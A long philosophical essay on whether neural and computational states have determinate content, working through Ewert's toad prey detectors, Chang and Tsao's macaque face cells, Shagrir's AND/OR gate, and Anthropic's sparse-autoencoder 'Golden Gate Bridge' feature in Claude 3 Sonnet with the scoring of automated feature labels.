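Ewert found that toads snap at the front end of a black worm-like stripe crossing a white background. When the stripe is white and the background black, they snap at the back end and usually miss. He traces both results to a response to darkening, which happens at the front of a black stripe and at the back of a white one. We could say that a toad that misses is right that something worm-like is there but wrong about its position. If the content concerns the place on the retina where the light has just dimmed, however, the toad is not wrong about the position either. Neander's point about added contents is sound, but each part of a combined content can still be either proximal or distal.

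Finally, philosophers differ in method. Some look for contents that make an animal's behaviour reasonable, which tends to favour food. Followers of the psychologist James Gibson hold that animals perceive opportunities for action, such as the chance to eat. Neander prefers to treat vision as extracting information from the retina. On that approach, a visual system must represent visible features before invisible ones such as food value, so she takes the content to be "worm-like".

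It is harder for Neander's rule to exclude contents more proximal than the worm-like object. Bergman points out that the pattern of light on the retina, or of excitation reaching the brain, is an even more immediate cause of the state than that object is. Neander has proposed ways to exclude such contents, but Bergman cites several critics who think they fail. Neander says that vision scientists ask how the system extracts information *about the distal source* from the light on the retina. That fairly describes what they want to know, but a pragmatist will say that it is a fact about their aims.

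### Whether pragmatism is a position of its own

Neander also argues that content pragmatism is not a stable alternative to the older views. She asks where aboutness originally comes from, since not everything can get it from something else, as a coin machine gets it from its owners. She distinguishes three answers. A dualist says that the aboutness of thoughts is a basic and inexplicable feature of the universe. An eliminativist says that nothing is really about anything and that science should stop talking as if things were. A naturalist says that aboutness is real and depends on facts that are not themselves about anything, such as facts about causes or evolution. As she describes the pragmatist, content isn't real, but ascribing it is useful.

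Her charge of circularity pushes the pragmatist towards dualism, because anyone who leaves the content of explanatory aims unexplained seems to treat it as a basic feature of the universe.

Next she asks whether ascribing content will still be useful in the long run, when we have taken everything into account. If it won't, the pragmatist is an eliminativist who is willing to keep ascribing content for now. If it will, it is hard to see how content could keep explaining so much without being real. Some philosophers are pragmatists about everything and hold that to be real is just to be useful in the long run, but then content is as real as electrons. So if ascribing content stays useful, the pragmatist ends up agreeing with the naturalist that content is real. Neander admits that the inference from "useful in the long run" to "real" may be too strong, and describes the problem as a tension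 that the pragmatist has to resolve.

Egan replied in the discussion of the paper that her account concerns the contents that cognitive scientists ascribe and was never a theory of the real nature of people's thoughts. She said it isn't dualist, because it does not treat content as fundamental, or eliminativist, because we will go on needing content for as long as we see ourselves as creatures who solve problems and make mistakes. She was agnostic about whether naturalists would succeed. Neander answered that a view that makes no claim about the nature of content can't compete with three views that do, and that she was no longer sure how far she and Egan disagreed. Egan made this reply to the charge of circularity in 2015, before she extended the gloss to beliefs in her book.

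At a conference that year Egan had also suggested that content ascriptions are idealisations. Physicists treat a slope as frictionless, though it isn't, because this helps them explain how things slide. The suggestion would answer the objection that nothing unreal can be useful in the long run, and Neander allows that it could support a separate position if someone developed it. But physicists can measure the friction they leave out. If a scientist idealises by saying that the M-state represents prey, there should also be some more exact truth that this simplifies. Egan could say that it is the whole set of correlations between the M-state and the toad's surroundings. Unlike the physicist's idealisation, however, this one would add something to the facts, because those correlations do not include a content.

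Neander made her largest concession to a commenter who described a pluralist view, on which one vehicle really has several contents because different methods would lead to different ones however long science continued. She agreed that her paper contained no argument against this view. Her hunch was that it is wrong, because a person thinking about a rabbit is thinking about a rabbit and not about undetached rabbit parts, and a finished cognitive science ought to reflect this. But she allowed that there might still be indeterminacy in lower-level processing of which the animal or person is unaware. The toad's M-state probably belongs to that kind of processing.

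### Chomsky's frog and cube

Chomsky's position is the simplest. In a 1995 passage that Egan quotes, he writes that there is "no meaningful question" about the content of a frog's representation of a fly or a moving dot. He says the same about people who see a cube in an experiment. A person may have the image of a rotating cube because a real cube is turning in front of them, an apparatus is flashing pictures, something else is stimulating the retina, or they are imagining it. Chomsky thinks we can study the inner structure without asking which of these it is about.

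Chomsky keeps the word "representation", but uses it for a kind of structure, not a relation to something else. Similarly, people can sort "dragon pictures" from other pictures even though there are no dragons. A "fly representation" in a frog would be a structure with a certain role in processing, such as setting off the tongue. When a pellet triggers it, there is no error, because the structure was never about flies. Chomsky thinks talk of problems, mistakes and misperception reflects our own interests and has no place in a science of the mind.

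Egan objects that on this usage too much counts as a representation, since intelligent systems have many inner states between input and output. Her main answer is that the notions of success and error come before the theory. Scientists set out to explain how an animal catches prey or sees what is around it, and calling something a capacity already distinguishes doing it from failing to do it. The gloss connects the mechanism with that capacity. She accepts that our interest in such things may be parochial, but says the same is true of our interest in living things, which are nothing special from the standpoint of fundamental physics.

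A reader of her later summary took this further and argued that even "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation, since one could describe the same processes in purely chemical terms. That may be so, but it doesn't follow that the frog's inner states have content. A hunt can fail without any inner state being mistaken, and so far we have needed the idea of failure only to describe the hunt. A toad that chases cardboard goes hungry whether its M-state misrepresented the cardboard as food or correctly represented it as worm-like.

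Egan's answer is stronger for the cube than for the frog, where "it ate" and "it missed" may be all the description we need. With the cube, the capacity is seeing, and we have to explain why a person sees a cube when the apparatus has only flashed some pictures. We can't describe this without saying how things look to the person and that they are not that way. A theory of the inner structure could still do without content, as Chomsky wants, but someone would then have to say how the structure explains *seeing a cube*.

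### Three readings of "nothing settles the matter"

People on several sides of this dispute could all say that nothing settles what the M-state represents, but mean different things. They might mean that we cannot know what it represents, that there is no fact of the matter, or that the only facts are relative to a purpose.

If the trouble is ignorance, the M-state has one content that we have failed to discover. That is a reason to be cautious about labels, not to give up realism. It is less clear what we are ignorant of. A film of the whole evolution of toads would show M-states leading to meals, and nearly all the successful hunts would have involved prey, food, something worm-like and a worm-like pattern on the retina. The film might rule out a strange candidate for the content, but it could not decide between these four, because they occurred together. A realist has to say that we lack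 the right theory of which part of the history counts, and further observation of toads is unlikely to supply it.

If no fact settles which candidate is *the* content, it is a mistake to search for a single one, as Dennett's argument about natural selection implies for equally good candidates. It doesn't follow that there is no content, unless we add the premise that whatever has a content has exactly one. Bergman compares the frog's state with a vague word. There may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but "bald" still has a meaning, and it plainly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. Similarly, nobody thinks that the frog's state represents distant helicopters. Bergman also imagines a sentence that is indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there", and remarks that a talking frog could still act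 on it.

Bergman suggests that the state has all of these contents, and that each plays a different part in explaining the animal. He contrasts this with Donald Davidson's view that different interpretations of a person may be equally correct and complete descriptions of one underlying reality. Bergman thinks a description of the frog's state is complete only if it mentions every content. He would perhaps allow even the retinal pattern as a marginal case.

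Facts about content could be relative to a purpose and still be facts. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Both speeds are real, though neither is the single correct one. If the M-state represents food relative to one method of explanation and something worm-like relative to another, this supports the view that it has many contents, but does not show that content is unreal. Neander makes this point against the pragmatist, since a naturalist can accept that content is relative to a method. The pragmatist also has to show that the choice between methods depends on what people want, and that no method explains the animal better than the others.

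These views differ about a toad that nobody is studying, which is chasing a strip of cardboard blown along by the wind. Neander would say that the toad's M-state is accurate, because the cardboard is worm-like. Millikan, who favours higher contents, would say that it is inaccurate. Bergman would say that it is accurate in one of its contents and inaccurate in another. On Egan's view, states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, so the M-state is neither accurate nor inaccurate until someone supplies a gloss. On Chomsky's view, it is neither, with or without a gloss.

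Bergman thinks we can accept indeterminacy in toads without having to accept it in people, because human beliefs take part in so much inference. We can form and use the belief that there is a fly in the room in countless ways, so its content can't be any particular sight or sound, or be fixed by any particular action. However we form or use the belief, using it tends to go well if there is a fly. He borrows part of this argument from Dretske, and illustrates it with an imaginary frog that learns to ignore small dark things that follow the pop of an air gun. It would be odd to say that this frog has got worse at representing small dark things, when it has plainly got better at recognising food.

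Real toads come a little closer to this than Bergman's description of the frog suggests. He says that, apart from some simple habituation, the frog can't learn new ways of telling prey from other things. Ewert reports that toads which associate a hand with food lose their normal selectivity, and that it returns if researchers inactivate a part of the forebrain involved in learning. He suggests that learning releases the tectal cells from inhibition. If the M-state is about worm-like things, such a toad has learned to make mistakes, whereas if it is about food, the toad has learned another sign of food. This favours "food" only slightly, because the toads seem to become less selective in general rather than better at picking out what is edible. Bergman also notes Schulte's suggestion to him that the content may change when learning changes what sets off the state.

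### How much failed theories can show

Philosophers disagree about how strong the argument from despair is. In the discussion that Gualtiero started, Egan said that minor adjustments to the existing theories would not help, and Aizawa could think of no major advance since 1993. Others were less impressed by the argument. One said that nearly all philosophical theories fail, so these were no worse than most. Another called the argument from failure weak but "something and not nothing".

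That last judgement seems right. Philosophers' failure to find the right theory supports "there is no fact" only to the extent that we would have expected them to succeed by now if there were one. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that there is a fact and that there isn't, and that if there were one, philosophers would have had a one in ten chance of finding the right theory by now. Their failure then raises the probability that there is no fact from 50 to about 53 per cent. If their chance of success would have been even, the probability rises to 67 per cent. Philosophy's usual record suggests a chance closer to one in ten.

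How the theories fail is more informative than the number of failures. Bergman observes that they tend to push content towards one end of his scale or the other. Millikan's approach makes content depend on what the animal needs for success, and Neander once objected to it with the case of a male hoverfly chasing a female. His success strictly depended on the female being fertile and not about to be eaten by a bat, so on Millikan's approach his inner state should represent all of that. Neander's own approach pushes content the other way, towards the retina. Each theorist adds a condition to keep content where it intuitively belongs, but they disagree about where that is. Bergman takes this disagreement as a sign that our ordinary notion of content doesn't settle the answer in cases like this.

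This gives only modest support to the view that a toad's state has no single content, because disagreement can have other causes. Neander would say that philosophers disagree about toads partly because they have not read about them. Bergman's argument does not affect Chomsky's position, since people whose intuitions diverge between "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" still share the intuition that the state is about something.

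Egan's positive case depends more on what scientists do than on the failure of theories of content. She finds it striking that scientists ascribe definite contents while philosophers are still looking for a theory that would justify this, and her explanation is that practical considerations determine which contents they ascribe. Ewert did write of prey detectors without waiting for anyone to settle what the cells represent. But he defined "prey" by the shapes that toads turn towards, and given that definition, his experiments needed no further decision about content.

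## Face cells in monkeys: whether neuroscience can treat content as optional

Ewert could describe the cells in a toad's brain without deciding what they represent. Johan Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists can't always do this. His example is a study of how monkeys recognise faces, where he thinks content is part of the theory proper and not only a gloss. If he is right, Egan is wrong about at least one well-known piece of neuroscience.

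### Two thousand faces and 205 cells

Macaques have several small regions in the temporal lobe, called face patches, whose cells respond much more to faces than to other things. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Le Chang and Doris Tsao used brain scans to locate six of these patches in two monkeys. They then recorded from 106 single cells in the middle patches (ML/MF) and 99 in an anterior patch (AM), which is probably the last stage of face processing in that part of the brain.

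To make their stimuli, Chang and Tsao took photographs of 200 people facing the camera and marked 58 points by hand on each. They call the positions of these points the face's "shape". They then warped every photograph so that its points moved to the average positions, and they call the remaining pattern of light and dark the face's "appearance". They used principal components analysis, a statistical method, to find the 25 dimensions of shape and the 25 of appearance along which the faces differed most. One shape dimension, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together. Any face can then be described by 50 numbers, which give its position in a 50-dimensional space. They generated 2,000 artificial faces from this space and showed each one for 150 milliseconds, three to five times.

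Each cell turned out to follow a simple rule. Its firing rate is roughly

r = c · f + c₀,

where f is the face's list of numbers, c is a list of weights belonging to the cell, and c₀ is a constant. The dot means that we multiply each number by its weight and add up the results, which mathematicians call taking the dot product. Imagine a cell with a weight of 2 for the width of a face, a weight of 1 for its brightness, and no others. A face with the values 3 and 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A much narrower and brighter face, with the values 1 and 5, also gives 7, so the cell can't tell them apart.

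Chang and Tsao tested this by designing faces for particular cells while recording from them. Across 22 cells, changes that should have made no difference to a cell's firing had only 8.5 per cent of the effect of changes along the cell's preferred direction. Even cells that seemed to respond to just a few individuals followed the rule. Most cells in the middle patches were more sensitive to shape, while most in the anterior patch were more sensitive to appearance.

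The researchers could also reconstruct the face from the firing. They used the responses to 1,999 faces to find a formula for the 50 numbers, then applied it to the face they had left out. When they compared the result with 40 faces, the closest match was the right one about 75 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent by chance. They also asked people online which of two faces a reconstructed face resembled more. People chose correctly 88.3 per cent of the time, or 69.6 per cent when the wrong face was very similar to the right one.

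Rossion and Taubert's (2017) commentary on the study rejects the claim that it "cracked the code" for recognising faces. They point out that others had long ago proposed that many cells together identify a face, so the idea of one cell per person was a straw man. They dispute how new and how complete the result is, but Heemskerk's argument does not depend on either. It needs only the simple rule and the division between shape and appearance.

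### Sorting cells by what they encode

Heemskerk accepts two conditions that Egan sets for including content in the theory proper. The theory must sort states partly by their contents, and a natural relation, rather than the theorist's wish to communicate well, must fix those contents.

Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao's study meets the condition about sorting because cells in both areas take a dot product, and differ in whether they encode shape or appearance. (He swaps the two areas in a few passages, but this doesn't affect his argument.) One could object that cells with different weights compute different functions, just as doubling a number and tripling it are different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle explains why a cell has the weights it has. Unless we say which features of faces the numbers stand for, we can't use them to explain how a monkey recognises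 anyone.

That is true, but Egan's theory proper isn't purely mathematical. It also has an ecological component, which lets her sort cells by what they respond to, some to the positions of the eyes and mouth and others to light and dark, without saying that they represent these things.

Heemskerk considers the ecological component too loose for this purpose. Faces occur together with hands, so a cell that responds reliably to faces also covaries with hands, which are irrelevant to recognising a face. He proposes an encoding constraint, that a state can represent only what the system can detect, and a decoding constraint, that it can represent only what later stages of processing can recover from it.

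Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second when the animal sees green and 100 times a second when it sees blue, but the cells that receive its signals respond to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A researcher recording from this neuron can tell green from blue, but the rest of the animal's brain can't use it to do so. Heemskerk takes the general worry from Lee de-Wit and colleagues, who complain that neuroscientists often study the information they can read from the brain instead of the information the brain itself can use. In another experiment he cites, only some of the information researchers could extract was related to behaviour.

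This limit on content doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, because whether the receiving cells can distinguish 50 from 100 is a fact about those cells. Egan could use the same limit to decide which correlations belong in the ecological component, a decision she had conceded the theorist's interests partly influence. Heemskerk also applies the limit strictly. Chang and Tsao give "shape" a technical definition but don't define "face", and he sees no sign that the cells encode faces as such. He concludes that calling the cells representations of faces is merely a gloss, so his realism covers "shape" and "appearance" but not "face", the usual label.

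There is still little evidence that the brain does this decoding. Chang and Tsao used a computer to recover the faces from cells they had recorded one after another. Heemskerk grants that someone still has to test whether later stages of the brain recover the same information. Newer work from Tsao's laboratory makes the test harder to pass. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 milliseconds after a face appears, face cells switch from a code suited to detecting faces to one suited to telling them apart. A decoder trained on the early responses failed completely on the later ones, and vice versa. A later stage that applied one fixed formula throughout would therefore recover the face during only part of the response.

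### A head or a picture of one

Heemskerk describes the shape encoded by these cells as distal. But Chang and Tsao's monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot while they saw pictures of the same size on a screen. The cells might represent the shape of a head, the arrangement of points in the picture, or the corresponding pattern on the retina. In the main experiment these three always varied together, so anyone who could recover one from the cells' firing could recover the others.

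Heemskerk's emphasis on technical terms makes the distal reading harder to defend. Chang and Tsao define shape as the positions of a set of points in a photograph and appearance as the brightness of 17,304 pixels, both of which are properties of pictures. Turning a head slightly also moves the points, and Chang and Tsao say that small changes of view would register as changes of shape. An unusual head facing forwards might then produce the same value as a more ordinary head turned slightly to the side, which makes the value easier to read as representing the image than the head.

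Decoding also can't rule out the image, the nearer link in the causal chain, as what the cells represent. The head affects the cells through the image, so they can't carry more information about the head than about the image. The nearer link therefore does at least as well as the head, as it does under Roche and Sober's rule about the best cause.

Heemskerk also proposes a test: a change in content must make a difference to the system itself. He imagines that all faces become flat, that each gives off its own sound, and that the shape cells come to respond to the sounds. The monkeys would either stop recognising faces or recognise them in a different way. But the cells in this example receive different signals, which would change the processing whatever the cells represented. A cleaner test, like Egan's story of Visua, would alter only the distant cause. Suppose a screen replaced every head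 around the monkey and sent its eyes exactly the light that the head would have sent. Nothing in the monkey's brain would change. By Heemskerk's own test, the cells' content didn't include the difference between a head and a screen, so the test supports a content closer to the eye than he intends.

Chang and Tsao's second experiment gives better evidence for a distal content. They recorded from 46 of the anterior cells while showing the monkeys faces in profile as well. A cell's preferred direction for appearance was much the same in both views, and a single formula could be used to identify both kinds of picture well above chance. A person's face and profile make very different images, so these cells seem to respond to something about the person. A critic can still say, as with the toad's sense of size, that the content is a longer list of patterns. The result also supports a distal content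 more for appearance than for shape, which is Heemskerk's main example, because earlier studies had found that cells in the middle patches, where shape predominates, prefer particular views.

Studies of more natural pictures also leave the matter open. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face cells in two macaques responded to the part of a picture where a face should be, given the position of a body, even if something else was there. "A face is there" describes this response more naturally than "a face-like pattern is there", though the body is part of the pattern too. But *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that when people see an illusory face in an object, the cells respond more to the object's parts than to their face-like arrangement.

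So encoding and decoding narrow down how finely to describe what a cell responds to, but not how far away that thing is. Heemskerk says we should look at studies of capacities that end in the outside world, such as recognising faces, and that would favour the head as the content. But then the content is distal because of the capacity we chose to explain, which is also Egan's view.

### Whether content is needed to find the vehicle

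Heemskerk assumes we know which states we are asking about. Mace and Roskies don't, which is why they object to Egan's realism about vehicles. Researchers have to work out how to divide the brain into vehicles. They look for activity that tracks some variable, provisionally take it to represent that variable, and then jointly revise their views of the vehicle, its content and the function it computes. Mace and Roskies conclude that content must be part of the theory, because we could not have found the theory's vehicles without it.

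Chang and Tsao found the face patches by comparing responses to faces with responses to bodies, fruit, hands and gadgets. They kept only cells that fired about twice as strongly for faces as for other objects, and measured each cell's preferences in a space made entirely of faces. Their rule explained 57 per cent of the variation in the cells' responses with this space, but only about 30 per cent when they described the same pictures using 50 features that did not separate shape from appearance.

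It can also be unclear what the vehicle is. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, asks whether it is a single spike, a sequence of spikes, a firing rate or the activity of a whole population. To find the same vehicle in another brain, researchers have to ignore many differences, for example by averaging. Mace thinks this justifies their practice but doesn't show that the vehicles are real. In the face cell research, Chang and Tsao counted all the spikes between 50 and 300 milliseconds after a face appeared, a period that includes the switch that Shi and colleagues later found. The cell's activity in that period could therefore be treated as a single state with one content or as two successive states with different contents.

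Mace and Roskies expect that Egan will have to give up her position and either say that vehicles also depend on the researcher's purposes or accept that contents are as real as vehicles.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that they confuse content with the facts that help determine it. One of those facts is which feature of the stimulus a cell tracks, and the cell's relation to that feature belongs to the theory proper. She says that Mace and Roskies don't address the real issue, which is whether such facts fix the content by themselves or only together with the theorist's aims. She agrees that a provisional content can guide research. A scientist may suppose that certain cells represent edges, discover exactly what makes them fire, and then revise the description. But it doesn't follow that the finished theory has to mention content.

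Egan seems to be right on this point. Given Chang and Tsao's results, we can say that certain cells fire in proportion to a weighted sum of positions and brightnesses, and that later cells probably use these sums to tell individuals apart. We don't have to add that the cells represent anything. Thinking about faces led the researchers to the right variables, but it is a fact about the cells that those variables fit better. Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory might do without content. They object to setting aside the work that led to it, which is a fair complaint about an account of scientific practice but not about an account of the finished theory.

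The uncertainty about vehicles remains, but it may not force Egan to give up the claim that they are real. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, describes it as a limit on what we know, and a severe one because she thinks the usual ways of overcoming such limits fail here. She still recommends pragmatism about vehicles. But researchers found the switch in the face cells by measuring them over shorter periods, so better measurements can resolve some uncertainties of this kind. In reply to a reader, Mace also agreed that much of the real explanation comes from causal organisation, which is close to Egan's view.

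### One device that computes AND or OR

Shagrir raises a different objection in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, arguing that content may help determine which function a mechanism computes. If it does, and content is a gloss, then the function is partly a gloss too. Egan can't answer this objection by appealing to the process of discovery, because it concerns the finished theory.

His example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can have a high or low voltage. The output is low only when both inputs are low.

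| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | high | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| high | low | high | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If high means true, the gate computes OR, because the output is true when at least one input is. If low means true, it computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. Cummins's demand for a direct interpretation doesn't exclude either reading, since both are equally simple.

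We can also get different functions by changing which voltages we group together. Suppose a device has three voltage levels, and its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and otherwise in the middle. If high means true, the device computes AND when we group the middle level with low, and OR when we group it with high.

Shagrir connects his gate to a robot arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface. In one arrangement, pressure produces a high voltage and the arm moves when the output is high. Pressure on either side then moves the arm, and we explain the movement by saying that the gate computes OR. In another arrangement, pressure produces a low voltage and the arm moves when the output is low. The arm then moves only if there is pressure on both sides, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes AND. Since the gate is the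 same in both arrangements, something outside it must make the difference, and Shagrir suggests that this is what the voltages represent.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan says that once we specify how the gate behaves under different voltages, nothing about its computation is indeterminate. This doesn't answer the objection, because the table already specifies that behavior and fits both functions. Her better answer is that the facts outside the gate that matter are causal, such as which voltage pressure produces, and that we can state them without saying that anything represents anything. Shagrir acknowledges that other philosophers appeal to causal relations or to the environment at this point. In an earlier paper, *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, he replies that content accounts better for these outside facts. The robot arm doesn't show this, since its wiring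 is enough to explain when it moves.

Egan's better answer still conflicts with her earlier claim that the function a mechanism computes belongs to the part of the theory that describes the mechanism in any environment. If the wiring around the gate determines whether it computes AND or OR, the function depends on the gate's surroundings, though not on its content. She could say that the computing mechanism includes the sensors and the arm, but Shagrir notes that the same trick can work on an entire system.

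Even if Shagrir were right, his argument wouldn't favour distal content over proximal content. In the first arrangement, the gate computes OR regardless of whether a high voltage represents an object touching the arm or a sensor in a certain state.

### Why the description fits

Orlandi raises a more general question for Egan. If describing a mechanism as computing a certain function predicts what it does, why does the description fit? The realist answer is that the mechanism really operates on states that have content. Orlandi also doubts that Egan's "mathematical content" is content, since it amounts to a mapping between physical states and numbers.

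Another possible answer is that the rule of weighted sums fits the monkeys' face cells because it is a good way to tell faces apart. Chang and Tsao trained a small artificial neural network to identify 500 people from pictures, without giving it explicit information about shape or appearance, and the units in its last layer also came to follow the rule fairly closely. This explanation refers to people and to the task of recognising them, which a realist will welcome. But it includes no claim that any unit represents a person, and it doesn't settle whether the content would be a person or a picture.

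Orlandi also objects that Egan begs the question when she argues that states of the same kind could have had different contents. Even if parts of the visual and auditory systems compute the same function, their states may still differ in kind, because what a state represents may be part of what makes it the kind of state it is. Orlandi compares this to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures and where.

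The comparison is a fair reply to Egan, who needs a reason for sorting states by their mathematics alone. But it doesn't settle whether a state represents its near cause or its far one. Like the thermostat in the sun, an altimeter in a storm can measure the near cause, air pressure, correctly and still give the wrong value for the far one, height. It counts as an altimeter because pilots want to know how high they are. For a brain, a realist needs something other than a user's interests, such as evolution or learning, to determine which cause a state represents.

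One would most expect a finished explanation to need content when it accounts for errors, since a correlation can be weak but not mistaken. Chang and Tsao's formula picked the wrong face about a quarter of the time when there were 40 to choose from, but Chang and Tsao could describe these failures without saying that any cell was wrong. Accuracy rose as they used more cells. But if a monkey mistook one companion for another, we would have to say whom it thought it saw. The monkeys in this study had no chance to make that mistake, because they received juice for keeping their eyes on a spot and didn't have to recognise anyone.

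## A Golden Gate Bridge feature: how features in language models get their labels

Researchers have far fuller access to a language model than Chang and Tsao had to a monkey's brain. They can read every number the model computes on any text they choose, change those numbers, and run it again. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had used this access to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized model. The most famous feature is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge".

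### From activations to a numbered direction

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for every token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) took this list from the middle of Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. They did not simply look at neurons, the network's individual computing units, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a pattern spread across many numbers.

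A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that searches for such directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list of activations x into a much longer list with one entry for each feature:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i).

The dot stands for a weighted sum, as in the rule for the face cells. Training sets the weights w_i and the constant b_i, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations by adding up directions d_i, each multiplied by the activity of its feature:

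x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty that grows with the total activity of the features. Suppose the activations are two numbers, 3 and 4, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. The total activity is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. This is why only a few features are active on any token, which is what "sparse" means here.

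The team trained three autoencoders on Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, and roughly 12 million did.

This training uses no labels for bridges or any other concept. It produces a set of numbered directions, and the bridge feature was number 31,164,353 in the largest set. Whether a concept gets a feature depends closely on how often it comes up in text. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They estimate that an autoencoder would need about a billion features in use to have one for a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens.

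### The evidence for the label

The label comes first from the text that activates the feature most strongly. In Templeton and colleagues' examples, a traveller hurries to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset, someone describes a park next to it, and someone else compares another bridge's colour with the Golden Gate's. The researchers then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label matched the text in about 1,000 instances of the feature firing, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all matched well. Weaker ones also occurred on text about similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

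It is harder to measure whether the feature fires every time the bridge comes up, because nobody has an unbiased way to generate text about a concept. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues tested the feature on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In all six languages, it was more active on average than any other feature. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

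Finally, they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while Sonnet answered questions. Sonnet would ordinarily respond to a question about its physical form by saying that it was an AI and had none. Now it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour, towers and cables (quoted in Beckmann and Queloz 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement for the general public, describes the feature as "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge".

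The tests in other languages and on pictures are the best evidence against a very proximal content, for the same reason that perceptual constancy is the best evidence against one in the toad's case. Greek letters and a photograph share no tokens with the English name. One could still propose a long list of token sequences and image patterns as the content, but only someone who knew about the bridge could say what belonged on the list. Another candidate, which has no counterpart in the toad, is that the feature is about a subject of conversation. The bridge is the subject of all the passages and pictures, whether or not anything in Sonnet represents the bridge itself.

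Another of Sonnet's features does not raise this difficulty. It fired on division by zero and on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a program, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The team concluded that it represents many kinds of error in code. When they set the feature to a large negative value, Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the fault. A fault in a program is in the text that Sonnet receives, so the feature's worldly cause and its textual cause are the same.

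### Scoring three labels for one feature

Templeton and colleagues chose features like the Golden Gate Bridge feature because they were straightforward to interpret. Nobody can study millions of features with the same care, so researchers have automated the work, usually in three steps.

1. They run the model over a large body of text and collect passages on which the feature fires strongly.
2. A person, or more often a second language model, reads some of these passages and proposes a description.
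3. A language model receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts which of them make the feature fire.

The label's score is the accuracy of the predictions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, used 20 new passages for each neuron, ten that made it fire and ten that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score over 100 neurons was 0.866 in a network built to keep most of its neurons silent, and 0.565 in a conventional one.

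We can apply this test to three labels for the bridge feature, using 20 invented passages. Of the ten active passages, eight name the bridge in English, one names it in Greek, and one mentions only an orange bridge in San Francisco. The ten silent passages are about other things. The token-level label "the English words *Golden Gate Bridge*" correctly predicts 18 of the 20 and scores 0.9. The topic-level label "text or pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge" and the worldly label "the Golden Gate Bridge" both correctly predict all 20 and score 1. The next table compares the three labels' predictions in a wider range of cases.

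| Input | Token-level label | Topic-level label | Worldly label | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An English sentence that names the bridge | fires | fires | fires | fires strongly |
| The Greek Wikipedia sentence | silent | fires | fires | fires strongly |
| A photograph of the bridge | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| A sentence about another San Francisco landmark | silent | silent | silent | may fire weakly |
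| A review of a band called Golden Gate Bridge | fires | silent | silent | untested |
| A request for a soup recipe, typed on the bridge | silent | silent | fires, if the feature detects the bridge's presence | same as for a request typed at home |

Sonnet receives the same text wherever the person asking for soup is standing, so the feature can't detect the presence of the bridge in the way that Marr's edge detector detects the presence of an edge. The worldly label therefore has to mean that the feature stands for the bridge as the bridge's name does. On that reading, the worldly label predicts the same activations as the topic-level label, so no score of this kind can distinguish the two labels.

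The two possible contents differ in what would count as an error. If the feature has the topic-level content, it fires correctly on a false report that the bridge has collapsed, because the report is still about the bridge. If the feature stands for the bridge itself, then like a name it is neither true nor false, and any error belongs to the larger combination of features that represents the bridge as having collapsed.

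The scores also depend on the choice of passages. "San Francisco landmarks" would also get 20 out of 20, unless one of the passages where the feature was inactive mentioned Alcatraz. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell significantly when the test used only random fragments of text, rather than also including the strongest examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to how the process is set up.

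### A description language for features

Ordinary English makes it easy to mix up the three kinds of label. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small formal language in which the describer has to choose between them. Its simplest element, the symbol, matches an exact string, such as "color". A lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring", and a field matches words from a whole domain, such as "red" and "blue". Describers can join these elements, make some optional, or restrict them to a context such as politics.

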